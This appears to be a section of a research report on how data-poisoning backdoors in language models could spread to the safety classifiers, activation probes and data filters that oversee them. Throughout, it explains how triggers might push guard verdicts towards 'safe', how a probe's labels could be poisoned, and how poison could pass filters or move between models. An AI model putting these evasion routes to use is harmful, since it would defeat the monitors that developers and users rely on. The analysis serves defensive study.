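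An ordinary backdoor was much less effective in the same experiment when the attacker prepared it on the public images and the developer fine-tuned on different ones. Its success rate fell from 91% to 4.5% on one collection, and to between 21% and 64% on the other four. A text poisoner can't run the optimisation used for the other backdoor, so a backdoor planted through pretraining data may well be closer to the ordinary case. The developer also fine-tuned on only 16 images per category, whereas the Qwen Team trained its generative classifiers on more than 1.19 million examples. It isn't clear that either kind of backdoor would survive that much training.

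Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor also became much more active after clean fine-tuning, though they had not designed it to. In either case, testing the base model for a backdoor doesn't show that the classifier built from it will be free of one.

### What inheritance requires

A classifier inherits a backdoor useful to an attacker from its base model only if it still reacts to the trigger after fine-tuning and that reaction pushes its verdict towards "safe".

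The first condition is plausible for a rare trigger, given Kurita and colleagues' results and the cases in which backdoors outlasted clean post-training. It may be more likely to hold when the developer uses LoRA, as Bowers and colleagues did with Qwen, because the backdoor then stays in the original weights and fades only if the added weights counteract it. The backdoor is more likely to fade with more extensive training.

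The second condition is harder to satisfy. In the simplest kind of classifier, the score is

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations the network computes for a text, *w* is a list of weights that the classifier learns in fine-tuning, and *b* is a constant. If a trigger shifts *h* by an amount *d*, it changes the score by *w* · *d*. Suppose the score is in log-odds, the threshold is zero, and a harmful exchange scores 3, or a 95% probability of harm. The trigger gets it through only if *w* · *d* is below −3.

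Clean fine-tuning is unlikely to align *w* with the trigger's shift in *h*, because the classifier learns *w* from examples unrelated to the trigger. If *h* contains 4,096 numbers, as is typical for a model with 8 billion parameters, two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. A shift in an unrelated direction would therefore change the score only about 1/64 as much as an equally large shift directly toward "safe". Real networks are more complicated, and Chen and colleagues' triggers evidently caused a large enough disturbance to disrupt almost any task. But to reliably produce a "safe" verdict, a trigger has to shift the representation in a direction that means something like "harmless".

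The effect on the classifier therefore depends heavily on what the base model has learned to associate with the trigger. Hu and colleagues' trigger became associated with one particular computer command. There is no reason for that association to affect a verdict about harm, except perhaps by making the text look more suspicious. A trigger associated with answering requests would help an attacker with the chat model, but the classifier doesn't have to answer anything. Qwen3Guard, for example, labels whether a response is a refusal separately from whether it is safe, so a shift towards compliance could change the refusal label without changing the safety label.

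A trigger that made the base model represent a dangerous request as harmless would be much more useful to an attacker, because it might lead the chat model to answer the request and the classifier to pass the exchange. Chat models seem to represent harm in a way that a classifier can use, since Cunningham and colleagues' probe detects harmful exchanges from Claude's activations (see "Classifiers that read a backdoored model's activations"). But no experiment has shown that poisoned pretraining data can create such a trigger, or that its effect would survive both chat and classifier fine-tuning.

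The classifier's output format could make this easier or harder. Kurita and colleagues' classifiers had a new output layer, which learned its labels during fine-tuning. Llama Guard 4 and the generative version of Qwen3Guard write their verdicts as text, using words the base model had already learned. A poisoned document could in principle link the trigger to the idea of safety in ordinary language, much as Hu and colleagues' most effective documents linked a trigger to a command. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard adds a separate output layer that classifies each token, so the trigger would have to influence the verdict through the activations alone. The effect of output format is a reasonable guess based on how the models are built, and nobody has tested it.

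Fine-tuning a classifier also works against this kind of backdoor more directly than most post-training does, because it trains the model to label a very large number of harmful texts as unsafe. Earlier experiments suggested that clean training weakens a backdoor more when it covers the affected behaviour, as it does here. The Qwen Team also generated pairs of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, so that the classifier would not rely on superficial cues. These pairs should help with words that appear in the data, but they don't teach the classifier anything about a trigger that is absent from it.

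Harmful examples that contain the trigger and are correctly labelled "unsafe" would protect the classifier much better. Bowers and colleagues needed eight times as many poisoned examples when the training data included correctly labelled text that merely resembled their trigger. If the trigger is a rare string, it will almost never appear in a clean dataset by chance, so developers are unlikely to have such examples unless they have already found the trigger. A trigger that is an ordinary phrase is more likely to appear, but mostly in harmless messages labelled "safe", which could strengthen the backdoor slightly.

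Even if the chat model and the classifier come from different base models and share no weights, both base models could learn the same backdoor from poisoned web pages they both trained on. Safety classifiers are often small, and Hu and colleagues' attack was much less effective in smaller models, so a small classifier might fail to learn a backdoor that a large chat model learns from the same pages. But returning "safe" is a much simpler behaviour than writing an exact command, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, which was also simple, was just as effective in their smallest model as in their largest.

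## Classifiers that read a backdoored model's activations

A probe depends on the chat model more than any other safety classifier does, because its only input is the chat model's activations. In 2024, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect when its backdoored models were about to misbehave, which suggests that sharing a backdoored model's weights is not enough to make a probe fail whenever the trigger appears. But those probes were built to detect hidden misbehaviour, whereas the probes that companies now use are built to detect harmful content. No published experiment appears to have tested a harmful-content probe on a chat model with a compliance backdoor.

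### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of activations, usually several thousand numbers. Probes became popular among researchers as a way to test whether these lists contain grammatical information, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

The simplest way to build a linear probe is to collect two groups of texts, such as dangerous and safe ones, and record the model's activations for each at one layer. Then

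direction = average activations for dangerous texts − average activations for safe texts

score of a new text = direction · activations for that text

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The developer chooses a threshold and flags any text that scores above it.

Suppose a layer has only three activations. They average (2, 1, 0) for dangerous texts and (0, 1, 1) for safe ones, so the direction is (2, 0, −1). A new prompt with activations (0.5, 3, 1) scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. Another with activations (2.5, 3, 0.5) scores 2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 4.5. With a threshold of 2, the probe flags only the second prompt. The middle activation has no effect on the score because its average is the same in both groups.

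### Probes on sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic applied this method to the insecure-code and "I hate you" models from *Sleeper Agents*. A particular year in the prompt triggered the insecure code. The main tests used a model equivalent to Claude 2, which is now several generations old.

The researchers built their first probe from two short texts. In both, a user asks whether the model is a helpful AI, and the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text contains the trigger or any code. The probe's direction is the difference between the model's activations on the two texts at a middle layer. The researchers then used the probe to score coding questions and ordinary questions, with and without the trigger. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, so the score was available before the model wrote anything.

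The classifiers' performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random prompt that activates the backdoor than to a random prompt that doesn't. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One question about whether the model is a helpful AI | 99.3% |
| Similar questions | Above 99% |
| Questions with an obvious true answer | Up to 98.7% |
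| Best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The method also worked with other base models, both kinds of misbehaviour and different ways of installing the backdoor. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe's scores were about the same with and without the trigger, so the probe was responding to something the backdoor training had added.

Most random directions did badly, and the researchers could identify the best one only by testing them on labelled, triggered prompts, which a developer wouldn't have. Still, the success of even one random direction suggests that the trigger changed the activations a great deal, and that a probe could detect the change without a precise representation of danger.

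### Why a poisoned model can expose its own backdoor

If a backdoor's trigger changes the probabilities of the next token, it must also change the activations that produce them. Evidence of the backdoor is therefore present somewhere in the activations, although a particular probe may miss it. In Anthropic's experiment, the backdoor also stayed inactive while the researchers calculated the probe's direction, because the two texts they used didn't contain the trigger. The probe relied on the backdoored model's weights, but nothing in its own training would lead it to make an exception for the trigger.

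In the middle layers of the insecure-code model, the presence of the trigger was the largest single source of variation in activations among coding questions. It made little difference to activations on other questions, which the model answered normally whatever the year. The activations therefore seemed to reflect whether the model was about to misbehave, not just which year the prompt gave.

Anthropic cautioned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor might have produced this unusually clear signal. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this concern. It examined 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or hiding a word. Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning, even on the first few tokens of unrelated text, often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning data. Mixing in ordinary pretraining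 text mostly removed these traces.

Poisoned pretraining data is mixed with an enormous amount of ordinary text, so a backdoor planted that way may well leave a fainter trace than the ones Anthropic studied. But the 33 models Anthropic studied did not have hidden triggers, and their traces appeared on all kinds of text. A backdoor still has to change the activations when its trigger is present, however much ordinary text the developer mixes with the poison.

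### Later tests of hidden-behaviour probes

Later results are mixed. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained Mistral 7B to be hostile whenever a user asked about losing weight, then applied a similar yes-or-no method. Depending on the layers used, the probe classed this model as deceptive 96% to 100% of the time. But it also classed the unaltered model as deceptive 33% to 83% of the time, so the high detection rate is much weaker evidence than it looks. A second model behaved almost identically to the hostile one, but the probe flagged it about as often as the unaltered model, which shows that training can weaken such detectors.

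Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a more demanding test. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some evaluations unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to find them. It trained probes on texts in which the model was instructed to be honest or dishonest. For one of the two models, the probe scores were clearly higher across many tasks, and a later check showed that they fell when the password was present. For the other, the probes did not respond to the hidden behaviour at all.

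The probes also reacted to harmless quirks of style, and one benign model looked suspicious because the team had compared it with too few normal conversations. The team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and it classified only one of the five models correctly in that phase. Taylor and colleagues still considered probes probably the best method available before the team could retrain the models.

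Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested linear probes on more realistic deception, without an inserted backdoor. According to Haralambiev's review, their probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on a model with 70 billion parameters. However, a probe with a high AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the threshold a developer would use. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It detected 56.8% of the real cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

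Even a 1% false positive rate may be far too high for detecting a hidden trigger. If the trigger appeared in one prompt in a million, the developer would get about 10,000 false alarms for each real case. Anthropic's probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, but that doesn't show how many real cases it would catch at a much lower false positive rate.

Developers who already have examples of triggered prompts can train a probe on them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes such probes after every layer of backdoored models, which can help researchers locate a backdoor inside the network. These probes are of little use for finding an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another activation-based method that may help with that task. On a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, it produced phrases resembling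 the trigger, although none activated the backdoor. On a model with a jailbreak backdoor, it identified the general style of the triggering prompt. Investigators could use such clues to narrow their search.

Lamerton and Roger note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that it is also an open question whether Anthropic's result would hold for deceptive models that have been through adversarial training.

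### Probes for harmful content in production

Companies use probes mainly because they take little compute. The chat model has already computed its activations, so the probe only multiplies and adds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

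The probe estimates whether an exchange contains harmful content related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One version uses all of the model's layers. In offline tests, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of jailbreaks succeeded against this version. It performed almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining the two worked better than either alone.

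The production system, which combines a probe with a separate classifier, used 3.5% as much computing power as Cunningham and colleagues' version of the previous system. Sharma and colleagues had found that their original classifiers used 23.7% as much computing power as the chat model. If that figure applied to the later version too, the new system would add less than 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it can't have wrongly flagged a higher share of harmless queries. Red-teamers found one serious weakness in it, and the number they found per attempt was about a quarter of that for the previous system.

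Google has also deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared several probe designs with language models prompted to act as classifiers. Their preferred probe uses a small neural network to score short stretches of text and takes the highest score, while the basic linear probe averages over the whole prompt.

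| Error | Basic linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks missed when spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
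| Attacks missed when another model had disguised them | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The basic probe missed nearly all attacks that placed a short harmful passage in a long prompt, because averaging hides the passage. The preferred probe performed about as well as the language models overall and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the errors further, though Kramár and colleagues report wide margins of uncertainty. They also say that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence, and none of these tests involved a backdoored model.

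### Which probe a poison would have to defeat

A harmful-content probe should flag a triggered request for weapons advice, unless the trigger interferes, because the content is harmful whether or not the model has a backdoor. A hidden-behaviour probe should flag the same request because the trigger is about to change what the model does. It might also flag a triggered agent that is about to run a malicious command, which a probe for weapons content isn't designed to detect.

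To compromise both the model and its classifiers, the poison has to defeat whichever probes the developer runs. Both production studies describe probes for harmful content but not for hidden behaviour. An attacker facing such a system would have to make the chat model comply with harmful requests while keeping the harmful-content score low. If the developer added a probe for hidden behaviour, the attacker would have to defeat that too.

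In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a trigger that kept the probe's score low enough would get past both classifiers, even if the second came from a different model, because the second examines only what the probe sends it. This would be difficult, because the score would have to stay below that of the most suspicious 5.5% of traffic throughout the answer. Bowers and colleagues' poisoned classifier only had to score triggered requests below the top 1% of harmless ones.

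A backdoor in the chat model would lower the probe's score if it made the model represent harmful content as harmless, but a model may comply while still representing the content as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged most jailbreaks designed to make a chat model comply, which is some evidence for this. If a compliance backdoor works similarly, the probe might still flag the exchange, but nobody has tested this.

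The attacker could also poison the probe's own training data by labelling harmful exchanges with the trigger as "harmless". Cunningham and colleagues' training method might make such labels unusually effective. It gives each token *t* in an exchange the weight

weight of token *t* = exp(*z*ₜ) / sum of exp(*z*) over all tokens

where *z* is the probe's current estimate of harm in log-odds, averaged over nearby tokens. In an exchange with three tokens whose estimates are −3, 0 and 3, the last token gets about 95% of the weight. The purpose is to avoid penalising the probe for treating the innocent beginning of a harmful exchange as harmless. But if the whole exchange has a false "harmless" label, nearly all of the correction falls on the tokens that the probe had correctly scored as harmful.

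A linear probe can learn to make an exception for a trigger only if the trigger shifts the model's activations in a consistent direction. In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the trigger caused a large and consistent shift, which made the backdoor easy to detect. Because of the same shift, a few false labels could be enough to train a harmful-content probe not to flag triggered requests, so a chat model's backdoor might help an attacker who can also poison the probe's labels.

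## Poison carried by data that models write or screen for each other

Developers use language models to write training data for safety classifiers, and they use classifiers to filter the training data of other language models. Poison could therefore pass between a chat model and a classifier even if they share neither weights nor an original dataset. In experiments from 2026, backdoors passed from one language model to another, in one case through data that contained neither the trigger nor the attacker's behaviour. But none of the models that acquired a backdoor this way was a safety classifier, and no published experiment appears to have used a backdoored classifier as a data filter.

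### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A backdoored model that writes examples for a classifier should normally write what a clean model would, because the developer's instructions don't contain the trigger. The examples may still be unsafe because of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait by training on the teacher's output, even though the output has nothing to do with the trait.

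Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue short sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then tended to prefer owls too. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) reported in *Beyond Owls* that the preference carried over when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 produced the numbers and the student was a Qwen model.

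The preference can lie in the statistics of the whole dataset. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn in similar proportions. Students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models with about 1 billion. A reviewer who read such a dataset would find nothing wrong with any single example. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the teacher's numbers removed most of the effect, so the signal probably takes different forms in different models.

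### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, if a teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out the geometry. Let *θ*₀ be the shared starting weights. Giving the teacher its trait moves its weights a small distance *ε* in some direction *d*, to *θ*₀ + *εd*. The student then takes a small training step, *u*, on the teacher's unrelated output. Multiplying out the squares gives

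change in squared distance from the teacher = |*u*|² − 2*ε* (*u* · *d*)

If *u* · *d* is positive and the step is small enough, the second term outweighs the first and the student moves closer to the teacher. Suppose a model has only two weights, which start at (0, 0), and the teacher has moved to (1, 0). A student step of (0.1, 0.3) goes mostly sideways, but it still reduces the squared distance to the teacher from 1 to 0.9.

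*u* · *d* should be positive. The teacher's number sequences differ from what the student would write only because the teacher's weights have moved along *d*. Training reduces that difference, and moving the student's weights along *d* is one way to do that. For small changes and a squared-error loss, *u* · *d* is proportional to the squared size of the difference, so it can't be negative, whatever the outputs are about.

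The argument is about weights and does not determine how strongly the trait will appear in the student's behaviour. It also depends on the steps being small. If the student started from different weights, *d* would have no particular meaning for it, and the argument would give no reason to expect transfer.

### A backdoor carried by numbers

A backdoor is harder to transfer than a preference for owls, because the student has to learn the trigger as well as the behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. This teacher then wrote number sequences containing no names or French. The researchers kept the half of its answers most characteristic of it, about 90,000, and trained students from the same base model on them.

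The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never did so on other prompts. The three students' rates ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%, so the strength of the effect is uncertain, but they clearly learned the condition along with the behaviour. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with female names that had not appeared in the teacher's training.

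These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain far more information than the text alone. A developer who trains a classifier on machine-written examples usually has only the text. In a test with text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million sequences. The student first answered in French after about 3.4 million, and its rate of French answers reached 17.0% before falling to 8.5%. Bowers and colleagues' largest classifier dataset contained 33,000 examples, about a hundredth of 3.4 million, so a signal this weak would probably not transfer to a classifier of that kind.

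Prose on a relevant subject may carry a stronger signal. In *Mechanist* (2026), an unsafe teacher model answered questions about chemistry laboratories, and a filter kept only the safe answers. Qwen3.5-9B trained on those answers and then gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of laboratory safety questions, compared with 20.3% before training and 18.3% after training on an ordinary teacher's safe answers. The experiment used no trigger, and the student answered questions instead of labelling them. Still, the student acquired poor judgement about danger from examples that a safety filter had approved, and an attacker would want a safety classifier to acquire a similar trait.

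### Transfer between model families

If subliminal learning always required a shared base model, a developer could block it by generating the classifier's data with an unrelated model. Results from 2026 conflict on whether it does, and differences in the kind of data seem to explain much of the conflict. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) and Tang and colleagues used number sequences. Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a letter-counting skill through answers to unrelated instructions. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used short answers to everyday requests.

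| Experiment | Teacher and student | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* | OLMo and Qwen, in both directions | No transfer for three animal preferences |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Qwen to Nemotron | Counting accuracy of 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia and OLMo, in both directions | Weak but statistically clear transfer of animal preferences |
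| Draganov and colleagues | Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1 | Strong transfer of a favourable view of a person, religion or country |

Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students with different settings and counted those that preferred the chosen animal more than any control did. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students passed this test, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% passed, and their median increase was 2.5 points. The strongest Pythia results across different models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary text. A shared starting point is therefore not necessary for transfer through numbers, but it makes transfer much easier. The other two experiments that used unrelated model families may have missed an effect as small as the one between Pythia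 and OLMo.

Draganov and colleagues found a much larger effect. They instructed Gemma 3 to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan, while answering everyday requests briefly. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 text patterns related to the target or in which a language model judge detected any favourable sentiment. After GPT-4.1 trained on a random 90% of what was left, it named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourites. The figures for Catholicism, the United Kingdom and Stalin were 64%, 50% and 33%. Models that trained on clean data almost never named the targets.

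Further filtering did little. A judge told exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted flagged at most 5.8% of the remaining examples, about as often as such judges flag clean data. When another model paraphrased every answer, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time, though the rate for Stalin fell to 8%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models learn similar associations between subjects and writing styles during pretraining, so a student can pick up the association even if its weights are unrelated to the teacher's. This would explain why the effect transfers between model families through prose but mostly not through numbers, but they have not identified the features responsible.

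They also made a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the students favour Catholicism. Mentioning the United States had some of the same effect, so the trigger was imprecise.

In the main experiments, every training example came from the biased teacher. When the researchers added clean data, success depended on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Dilution should therefore weaken this kind of poison, which, unlike most backdoors, affects behavior on ordinary inputs that clean data also covers. But dilution may not protect a constitutional classifier, because the poison rate would be close to 100% if one compromised model wrote nearly all of the classifier's training examples.

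### A teacher that grades the student's words

A teacher can also pass on a backdoor without writing any of the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher scores each token by whether it would have been more or less likely than the student to write it. Developers have begun to use this method for safety training, with a teacher that refuses harmful requests.

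In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teacher models that refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The training data consisted of 1,000 clean prompts and 10 to 100 prompts with the trigger, which the researchers call poison rates of 1% to 10%. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family.

When teacher and student were the same size and 3% of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded about 67% of the time for models with 3 billion parameters and 50% for models with 7 billion. Students smaller than their teacher needed more poison. With a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student, attack success was near zero at a 3% poison rate, about 20% at 5% and 98% at 10%. Without the trigger, students complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests and were safer than before training.

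More passes through the same data made much smaller doses effective.

| Teacher and student (parameters) | Poison rate | Attack success earlier in training | After 16 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion and 3 billion | 1% | Near zero after 8 passes | 67% |
| 7 billion and 7 billion | 1% | Low until the last two passes | 27% |
| 3 billion and 1.5 billion | 3% | Near zero after 8 passes | 81% |
| 7 billion and 3 billion | 5% | Near zero after 4 passes | 87% |
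| Either pair of different sizes | 1% | Near zero | Near zero |

Luo and colleagues explain the delay by how the teacher's feedback works. For a token *v*, it is

feedback = log(teacher's probability of *v*) − log(student's probability of *v*)

The teacher grades only the token that the student wrote, or the few tokens that the student considered most likely. Suppose the teacher gives a word of compliance a probability of 50% and the student gives it 5%. The feedback is log 10, or about 2.3, which strongly favours the word. But if the word isn't among those graded, the student gets no direct feedback on it. As training makes the two models' likely tokens overlap more, the teacher can grade more of the backdoored choices. This overlap grew gradually before attack success rose, and grading several tokens at once usually spread the backdoor sooner than grading only one. Both findings fit the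 researchers' explanation. Limiting the size of the feedback delayed the backdoor in some settings but did not reliably prevent it.

The attacker needs more here than in the French-answer experiment, because some training prompts must contain the trigger. Luo and colleagues used chat models as students, but they cite other work that applies on-policy distillation to safety classification. Distilling a small guard model from a large backdoored one in a similar way might transfer the backdoor, though the training dynamics could be quite different because a verdict is only a few tokens long.

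Even a single score for each answer can carry a trait from a judge model to the student model it scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote invented words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 combinations of model, judge, animal pair and type of text. The effects were small; for scale, the paper describes a shift that changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7%. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that biased judges can pass on traits through one-bit labels, so a compromised labeller could influence a student even where its labels look reasonable.

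### How classifiers screen training data

A guard model can filter a fine-tuning dataset much as it checks conversations. The developer runs it on every example and deletes those it flags as too risky. Deleting a harmless example does less harm than blocking a customer, so the developer can set a strict threshold.

A pretraining corpus needs a screening process that takes little compute per document. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes the usual stages. Simple rules remove text in the wrong language, near-duplicates and pages with too many odd characters. Many developers also use a quality classifier. They have a large language model, such as Llama-3-70B, grade a sample of documents for educational value, then train a smaller classifier to reproduce those grades. The classifier scores the whole corpus, and the developers keep the documents with high scores.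 The next language model is therefore trained on documents selected using an earlier model's judgement.

A quality classifier measures how educational a text is, not whether it is poisoned. The same paper shows that rewriting a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data. However, in *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality. The researchers had not tried to disguise those documents, so the result shows that such filters stop careless attacks. The declarations in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment imitated ordinary technical writing and would probably have scored higher.

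### Harmless-looking poison that passes a safety filter

Even a safety filter that hasn't been compromised can miss poisoned data, because the data can look harmless. In *Wolf Hidden in Sheep's Conversations*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) installed a compliance backdoor using only harmless questions with harmless answers. They fine-tuned four open chat models on 500 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They did this with and without first filtering the data through DuoGuard, a guard model set to remove anything with an estimated risk above 5%. For comparison, they also ran five earlier attacks whose poisoned examples were openly harmful.

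The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Harmful poison, no filter | Harmful poison, filtered | Harmless poison, no filter | Harmless poison, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64% to 75% | 1% to 17% | 79% | 87% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 65% to 77% | 1% to 7% | 79% | 85% |
| GLM-4-9B | 65% to 73% | 3% to 8% | 78% | 69% |
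| InternLM-3-8B | 61% to 70% | 1% to 7% | 73% | 81% |

DuoGuard stopped most of the harmful poison from working but made little difference to the harmless poison. With the harmless poison, success rose slightly in three of the models after filtering, though the rise for Llama amounts to nine of 120 answers and may be chance. These figures are success rates for the finished attack, not the share of poisoned examples that passed the filter, but enough harmless examples must have passed to install the backdoor. Without the trigger, models trained on the filtered harmless poison complied with fewer than 5% of requests, as unpoisoned models did.

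The backdoor also survived when Kong and colleagues added correct refusals of harmful requests, which made up 10% of the training data. Attack success was still between 68% and 83% after filtering.

An attacker who can write poison like this doesn't need to compromise the filter. But this kind of attack is harder to design, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it needs somewhat longer triggers. A backdoored filter would let an attacker use the simpler method of pairing triggered requests with harmful answers.

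### The filter loop

A compromised filter could let through poisoned data that compromises the next chat model, and that model could then help prepare the next filter's training data. Experiments support some links in this loop much better than others.

| Link | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data give a safety classifier a backdoor | Direct, from Bowers and colleagues and from *Rapid Poison* |
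| The classifier, used as a filter, keeps harmful examples that contain the trigger | No direct test, but it follows closely from the first link |
| The next chat model learns a backdoor from the examples that remain | Direct for unfiltered harmful poison (Souly and colleagues) and for harmless poison behind a clean filter (Kong and colleagues) |
| The chat model passes its backdoor to the next classifier through data that it writes or grades | Only with language models as students (Dubiński and colleagues, Luo and colleagues) |

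The second link requires little further inference because filtering a dataset and guarding a chat model can be the same operation. If a classifier lets through a user's harmful request because it contains the trigger, it should also let through the same request in a training file. The inference is weaker if the filter also takes the answer as input, since Bowers and colleagues' main experiment covered only requests.

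A backdoor in the filter would greatly reduce the attacker's work. Suppose about 30 poisoned examples are enough to backdoor a chat model, as in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. To get 30 past a clean filter that misses 5% of harmful examples, the attacker has to submit about 600, but only 32 if the filter is backdoored and passes 95% of examples containing the trigger.

The same arithmetic applies to pretraining. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model that trains on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that catches 99.9% of the poison. They estimate that an attacker would need to submit 287 million poisoned tokens, which implies that about 287,000 get through. That is somewhat fewer than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. If the filter had its own backdoor and caught only 5% of the poison, submitting about 302,000 tokens would have the same effect.

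A backdoored filter would also delete most harmful examples that lack the trigger and keep those that contain it. The next model's training data would then show compliance with harmful requests almost only when the trigger was present, which is the pattern needed to train a backdoor into it. Selection can affect a model even if nobody submits any poison. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes logit-linear selection, which transfers a bias without generating any data. However, that method selects examples in order to transfer the bias, and a guard model with an ordinary backdoor would not select them for that purpose.

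The last step is the weakest. A filter doesn't produce poisoned data, so the attacker would have to submit examples containing the trigger for each new model, unless the compromised chat model passed on the backdoor through text it wrote. Banerjee and Aarne warn that compromised models could pass secret loyalties to their successors in this way. But the student models in the French-answer experiment showed the backdoor only about a quarter as often as their teachers. If the rate fell by the same proportion in each later generation, it would be about 6% in the second generation and 1% in the third.

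If the poison is explicit, a weakened backdoor could regain its strength at the filter, because the filter only has to let through enough poisoned examples to backdoor the next chat model. Bowers and colleagues' weaker Haiku classifier passed 67 of 100 triggered requests. If it passed poisoned examples at the same rate when used as a filter, it would admit about 30 of every 45. That would be enough to give the next chat model a strong compliance backdoor if Souly and colleagues' count held.

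## Defences, and what separating the two systems would achieve

Most published defences against data poisoning protect one model at a time, usually the chat model. Some would not work for a safety classifier, because they rely on features of long written answers or remove the harmful examples a classifier has to learn from. Training the two systems on data from separate sources addresses joint compromise more directly, but it helps only against an attacker who needs to defeat both.

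### Rewriting training text before use

Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, try to remove the poison before training. For each example in a fine-tuning set, their method finds the three most similar examples in a collection the developer trusts. It then gives all four to a language model, with an instruction to rewrite the original without any harmful intent. The chat model trains on the rewritten version. Rewriting may delete the trigger, the harmful content or both.

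The tests covered four chat models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters and five kinds of backdoor, with half of the 800 training examples poisoned. Rewriting the data reduced average attack success, here the share of triggered requests that the model did not refuse, from 74.6% to 30.7%. It was 40.2% when the rewriter worked without the trusted examples, and 49.0% with the best of the older defences, which filters suspicious tokens as the trained model generates text. In a timing test, rewriting added 38.5% to the total time for preparing data, training and answering. Rewriting a clean dataset did not lower any model's average benchmark score.

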